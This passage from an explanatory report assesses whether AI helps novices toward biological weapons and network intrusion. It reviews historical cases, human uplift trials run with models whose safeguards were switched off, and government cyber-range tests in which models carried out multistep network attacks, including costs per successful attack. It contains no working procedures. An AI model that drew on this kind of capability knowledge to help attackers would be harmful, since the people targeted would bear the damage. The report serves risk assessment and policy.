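The programmes she studied were military and needed to produce agents reliably and in large amounts, whereas a terrorist with a contagious disease might settle for much less. Laboratory methods have also become simpler since the Cold War, and companies now sell services that scientists once had to perform themselves. Her cases show that the work was very hard for well-funded experts in the twentieth century, but how much easier it has become is disputed.

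### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the closest thing to a test of what a private group could do with biological weapons. It had great wealth, its own laboratories and members with university training in science, and its leader believed that the end of the world was near. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed no one.

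The cult did better with chemicals. Bale and Ackerman cite an observation that it was the first non-state group to use an actual chemical warfare agent. Its sarin attack in Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 and sent thousands to hospital. But the factory it had built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and it made the subway batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

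In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that the same obstacles held back Aum and the large state programmes, and that secrecy made these obstacles worse. People hiding from the police can't ask outside experts for help or talk freely with colleagues, so knowledge spreads slowly within the group. Aum also tended to give important jobs to loyal members, who were not always the best qualified.

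Aum's record supports more than one conclusion. The group failed at most of what it tried, despite advantages that no lone attacker would have. But it kept trying for about five years with little interference from the police, and eventually killed people with a nerve agent. A group that made fewer mistakes or got better advice might have killed many more.

### Could an AI tutor supply the missing knowledge?

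The tacit-knowledge argument was a response to the view that textbooks and published papers were enough to build a weapon. An AI system might also provide some of the coaching that apprentice printers got from their masters, including the troubleshooting that Amodei worries about.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a weapon from anthrax, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At every stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he finally admitted that it wasn't so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. She tells the story to show how many obstacles experts overlook, but it also shows that they could put a good deal of their unwritten knowledge into words once somebody asked the right questions. An AI tutor could plausibly supply some of that knowledge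 if enough of it is in the model's training data or the model can work it out.

Other parts of the skill are harder for a model to supply. Explaining how to recognise a healthy culture does not give someone a practised eye or steady hands. The weapons programmes were secret, so a model may have learned little about problems that arise only in that work. A novice may also be unable to tell when the model is wrong. Experiments that give novices AI help with laboratory work are the best way to find out how much these limits matter.

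AI could help more with secrecy. Each specialist a group recruits might talk to the police or refuse to go on. A group that can put its questions to a model could need fewer of them, though the developer of a closed model might notice the questions. A model could also make up for members' poor qualifications, which were one of Aum's weaknesses.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that the main barrier to making biological weapons is tacit knowledge. If she is right, an AI system that supplied this knowledge would remove the obstacle that has mattered most, so in one respect her argument is a reason to worry more about AI. Better advice would change little if the main barrier were materials, as it is for nuclear weapons. People often cite the tacit-knowledge argument as a reason not to worry about AI and biology, but it is reassuring only as long as AI systems teach practical skill poorly.

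### The 2017 leak and WannaCry

Software can let people do things they don't have the skill to do themselves. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later, somebody used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking on anything. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report on its effects on England's National Health Service.

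The attack disrupted at least 80 of the NHS's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, although it did not specifically target the NHS. Of these, 34 were locked out of devices and 46 had other problems, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

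Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw in March, a month before the leak, reportedly because the NSA had warned it about the theft. In both March and April, the NHS's digital agency told organisations to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so installing the patch would have protected them. The health department had no formal way to check whether organisations had followed the advice. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

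Luck limited the damage. WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address before locking a computer, and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address on the first evening, which stopped the program from locking more devices. The attack also began on a Friday, so most family doctors had the weekend to recover. The NHS had a plan for cyberattacks but had never rehearsed it locally, which made things worse. Some staff could not use email and coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones.

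The following month, Russian military hackers used the same leaked tool in an attack known as NotPetya. The malware could also spread using stolen passwords, so it reached some computers that had the patch. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

WannaCry is weaker evidence about what amateurs can do than it may seem. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, so the tool passed from one state to people working for another. Criminals used it too, but the two most damaging attacks came from states. The leak strengthened groups that already had hackers, money and a motive.

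If someone stole a powerful AI model, nobody could recall the copies, as with the leaked hacking tools. The model could be harder to defend against, though. One patch closed the flaw that the tool behind WannaCry relied on, but no single patch would protect people from a model that could look for new flaws.

### What separates the cases

Four differences explain most of what happened: whether attackers could get the materials, how much practical skill they needed, what another copy cost, and how quickly defenders could respond.

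| | Materials | Practical skill | Cost of another copy | Speed of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | On open sale | Moderate | Low, but someone had to manufacture it | Years, through laws and policing |
| Kalashnikov | Scarce until states exported it | Little | Low, but it took a factory | Slow, because old rifles still work |
| Nuclear weapons | Extremely hard to produce | Great | High, because each bomb needs more material | Decades of treaties and inspections |
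| Biological weapons | Mostly dual-use and on sale | Great, and different for each agent | Low in principle, since organisms multiply | Often months or years for a new vaccine |
| Leaked hacking tools | An ordinary computer | Little for basic use | Almost nothing | A patch already existed, but many people had not installed it |

Weapons and tools that were cheap and required little skill spread quickly in every case. Nuclear and biological weapons stayed rare, and each required nuclear material or practical experience that money alone could not quickly provide. AI mainly reduces the need for skill, so its effect should be largest where skill is the only thing an attacker still lacks, as in much hacking. Skill could also become the last barrier in some biological work, because most of the equipment is on sale.

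Fast defence matters most when a single attack can do enormous harm. European governments had more than thirty years to learn how to deal with dynamite, and their mistakes did limited harm because each bomb killed few people. The NHS had about two months to install a patch, and many of its organisations failed to do so. A new contagious disease might allow a similar amount of time, but there would be no vaccine ready to distribute at the start.

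## Experiments that give AI systems to novices

Practical skill may be the last barrier to some biological work, so it matters how far AI can lower it. To measure how much AI helps, researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then set everyone the same task. Most of these experiments concern biology, where experts have long disagreed about how much an untrained person can do. The tasks involve harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, written plans or exam questions, so nobody makes anything dangerous.

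### The first studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got an outline that covered several stages. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine. Nobody tested whether the outline would work.

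In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the think tank RAND, 36 people planned a hypothetical attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The models refused some requests, so the experiment partly measured their safeguards.

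OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to the model. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than those without. These differences were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. With about 25 people in each group being compared, the study could also have missed a real but modest improvement.

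None of these studies put anyone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the few other studies that did as very small or brief. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with ten novices. It found a slight advantage for those with AI but was too small to show that the advantage was real.

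### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues then ran a much larger trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

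The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a long list. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
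|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure, because someone who fails any of them cannot make the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people complete all three tasks.

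Active Site's trial gives only weak evidence that AI didn't help. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few completions, one or two lucky people can swing the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

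Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a trial of this size would probably have detected such a gap. At the rates they actually saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

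Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for each task's difficulty and each participant's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. A small benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely. But they chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance.

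If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The trial shows no sign of this, and the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. The steps were not independent, because cell culture was a prerequisite for virus production and some participants were probably good at all the tasks. Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks would predict that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would finish, far fewer than actually did. Threat models that multiply average success rates can therefore underestimate what the most able novices can do.

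Other results also point to a modest benefit. The AI group finished cell culture about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

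More than half of the internet group, who had no AI, learned cell culture within eight weeks. Cell culture involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, the sort of tacit knowledge that people supposedly need a teacher to learn. The group found molecular cloning much harder, although more of that task is planning that people can do at a computer.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

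Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to do in text. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Some participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photographs of an experiment. More practice with AI might have helped, but participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at cell culture than the others.

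The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted all 56 people who requested the right materials, which gave a success rate of 21% and made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

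Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes explain part of the low uplift. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who got the plan right may have been more capable in general, in which case 41% is too high for everyone else.

By a rough calculation, the planning errors could matter a lot. If better advice had given the right plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The assumption is generous, but if it held, the AI group's slight disadvantage would become a substantial advantage on the task where AI helped least.

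Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But most people in the 2025 trial failed even with a correct plan.

### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some.

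Ten participants came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months, they answered many written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were roughly 3.5 times as accurate, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. They report the increase as 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Scores were low partly because many questions counted as right only if the participant selected every true statement from a list.

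On one test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The comparison may favor the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

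The best AI model working alone usually did better than novices with AI. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices using them. A novice who gets answers from several models has to choose between them and may reject the right one. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

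Novices with AI clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, so this comparison is the least reliable one.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar uplift for another desk task, writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those without it (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The change in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 5% did, AI would raise the rate to about 20%, and if half did, to about 82%.

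### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between the two studies is large, but smaller than the headline numbers suggest, because they express their results differently. Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. Converted to the same measure, the estimate from Zhang and colleagues is about 3.5. If 5% of answers are right without AI, their interval becomes about 2.4 to 5.3 times that baseline, which slightly overlaps Active Site's range of 0.74 to 2.62.

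The type of work explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. A good answer from the model can be the finished product in a computer task, but in a laboratory a person has to understand the answer, carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers the same explanation for the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

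Zhang and colleagues think the digital uplift they found came partly from AI finding the right source. In one of their tests, a long virology design task, everyone received the main published paper on the method, and people with AI scored no better than people without it (53% versus 58%). This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

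The participants' backgrounds and experience also differed. Half of Active Site's volunteers studied biological subjects, so they may have needed less help with basic concepts than philosophy graduates did. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, which would have helped them get better answers.

These differences also show why high scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, do not reliably predict what a novice can do. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the information needed to answer them. A beginner may not know what to ask or which details matter. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. Yet o3 was among the models that gave Active Site's novices so little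 help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, similarly notes that tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

Active Site's trial is most relevant to the threat from a lone novice who has everything except skill. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial does not show whether AI would help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways the participants were worse off than a determined attacker, who could study at home, ask other people and take longer than eight weeks.

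The study by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to planning and design. Better planning helps a lone novice with only one of many steps. A group that includes someone with good laboratory skills but lacks specialist knowledge could benefit more, as Aum Shinrikyo perhaps would have. This is an inference, because nobody in the study had such skills. Laboratory robots may also narrow the gap between digital and physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA.

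### Developers' trials and newer models

AI developers have also run a few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial. It presumably left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study because of its age. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections.

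The trials with 2026 models have mostly used trained biologists. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which people with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

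| Group | People | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But even the best protocol contained two critical errors, so none would have worked as written. The group with Opus 4.6 made more errors than an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that results can vary a lot between groups of ten, though the earlier group also had four days to use its 16 hours instead of three. In five attempts working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists it had helped.

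By September 2026 Anthropic was testing whether general biologists with AI could match specialists. In an exercise it reported for Claude Mythos 5.1, five teams each had a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Each team had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher on average than the three without, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Every team had AI, so the exercise cannot show how much AI contributed, though seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

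Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others kept the errors in their work. This is consistent with what happened to Active Site's novices and suggests that trials with experts cannot replace trials with beginners.

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applies the protections it would use if the model could. OpenAI made a similar choice in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where it treats its July 2026 models as having "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. Both companies chose their safeguards under uncertainty, and these choices do not mean that either has observed novices succeeding.

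The most direct challenge to Active Site's result comes from unpublished internal studies at AISI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that these studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with AI and without it. Until AISI publishes how many people succeeded in each group, its finding is weak evidence of uplift.

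The meaning of "uplift" also depends on what a model is compared with. Anthropic said in 2025 that it compared its models with the internet because that was the most accessible alternative. By 2026 it was measuring uplift against the tools of 2023, before AI models were so capable. For most people, the alternative to the newest model is now an older or cheaper one. A new model could add little compared with last year's and still leave novices far more capable than they were in 2023.

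### Novices and hacking

There seems to be no public trial in cybersecurity comparable to Active Site's. The closest is a case study of one undergraduate with no hacking experience. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes how the student used a system of AI agents on problems from a national competition in which people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers. The agents let the student try many strategies quickly. But a study of one person with no comparison group cannot measure uplift, because the same student might have learned quickly from ordinary tutorials.

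This gap matters less than a similar gap in biology would, because an AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself. A test of the agent alone therefore comes closer to showing what a novice could do with it. People still have to choose targets, pay for the service and recover when the agent gets stuck, which the attacker in the firewall campaign often failed to do. A controlled trial could show how much those tasks hold beginners back.

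### What results from mid-2025 show about present models

Both February 2026 studies used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks of Active Site's trial. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The uplift estimates are therefore out of date and probably understate how much the strongest current models, without safeguards, could help a novice.

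People who use those models through their developers' services face safeguards, which might reduce the uplift. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the safeguards helped much in 2025, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. This doesn't show that they found the safeguards easy to get round, and developers have since added stronger filters. The old estimates may apply better to open-weight models. AISI estimated that these lag closed models by four to eight months, so anyone can probably now download a model as good as those in Active Site's trial.

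The results for people without AI will stay relevant longer, because they don't depend on which model was tested. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 people. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a strong record in general forecasting expected 8% and 16%.

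After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad planning had caused the failures. If newer models have fixed much of the bad planning, 7% may be too low. No published trial has yet repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

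In METR's post, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, recommends running large trials about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to a trial costs little extra. Time and staff are harder problems. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. If a trial finds large uplift after a model's release, the developer can still tighten the safeguards on a closed model, but for an open-weight model the result would come too late.

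## Tests of what models can do, what they cost and how soon open copies follow

Testing a model directly takes far less time than running a trial with people. Active Site's trial took more than a year, while the UK's AISI tested one of OpenAI's strongest models over four days in November 2026. Evaluators can give the same tests to each new model and see how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The most useful public results are about hacking.

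### Why leaders come first and others follow

The cost of training an AI system to a given standard falls quickly. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost about $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between spending and performance like this:

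p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance each year.

Improving efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people and companies can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a particular dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, then the smaller one, and finally the individual, by which time the large company's models can do much more.

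By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for the image task about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost of training roughly tenfold in about 22 months. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, so training an equally good model would still cost about $1 million three and a half years later. Language models may not follow the rates for image recognition, but if they did, it would be many years before an individual could afford to train one as good as GPT-4.

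Individuals do not have to wait that long, because they don't have to train their own models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without paying to train it. Someone who steals unpublished weights can do the same. The delay that matters most for individuals is therefore the time until somebody publishes a comparable model.

The leading AI developers will not always be the first to reach a dangerous ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, so a fairly small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. A developer might also release a model without noticing what it can do.

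The leaders can also lose their advantage if a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost nothing. If a form of attack had such a ceiling, defenders could not rely on better AI to protect them. Pilz and colleagues add that better AI may not be enough in biology anyway, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

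### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which AISI sorted by the experience a person would need to do them.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
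| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The main range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

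The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. At all four levels of the narrow tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

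The evidence is most limited for the most serious abilities, because only eight of the narrow tasks were at expert level and AISI has few ranges. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July comparison used closed models from before those jumps, so the lag it measured does not show how soon open-weight models will catch up with newer closed ones.

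The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. A 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) These prices are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

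A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models always solved. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Someone who needs only a moderately skilled model can therefore save a lot by using one with open weights. AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

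### Kimi K3 and harder work

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

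The gap was wider on the hardest tasks. A test called ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how close it gets to a working attack. At worst, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

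The size of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 finished it about three months later, in July, in one of ten attempts. The best closed models finished it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's one success would matter to an attacker who can make many attempts, but the model had not caught up in finishing the test reliably or in gaining full control over a victim's browser software.

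### Later measurements

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, tested it on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, where it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better.

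Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure covers only the successful runs, and failed runs cost about as much, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per success.

The research group Epoch AI separately measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores on several hacking tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

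| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

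These results agree fairly well, considering they come from different tests and models. But a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open-weight models have come closer in ability, because closed models may be improving faster. AISI tracks improvement with a "time horizon", the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can if the horizon doubles every eight months, and 2.4 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of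 performance", since some tasks that humans do quickly are hard for AI and some that take them longer are easy.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it, and neither did Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 in later tests.

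GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time was 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compare those five hours with the five months that people spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one, so it doesn't show how quickly human attackers would have broken in.

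Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that limit hacking help in public use.
- The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left less to search, but also fewer ways in.

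Because of the setup mistake, the result is better evidence about moving through a network after a break-in than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately.

Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. All 12 runs used the same network, so they don't show how the model would do on others. AISI was also struck that the models formed and tested ideas about where the network was weak and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

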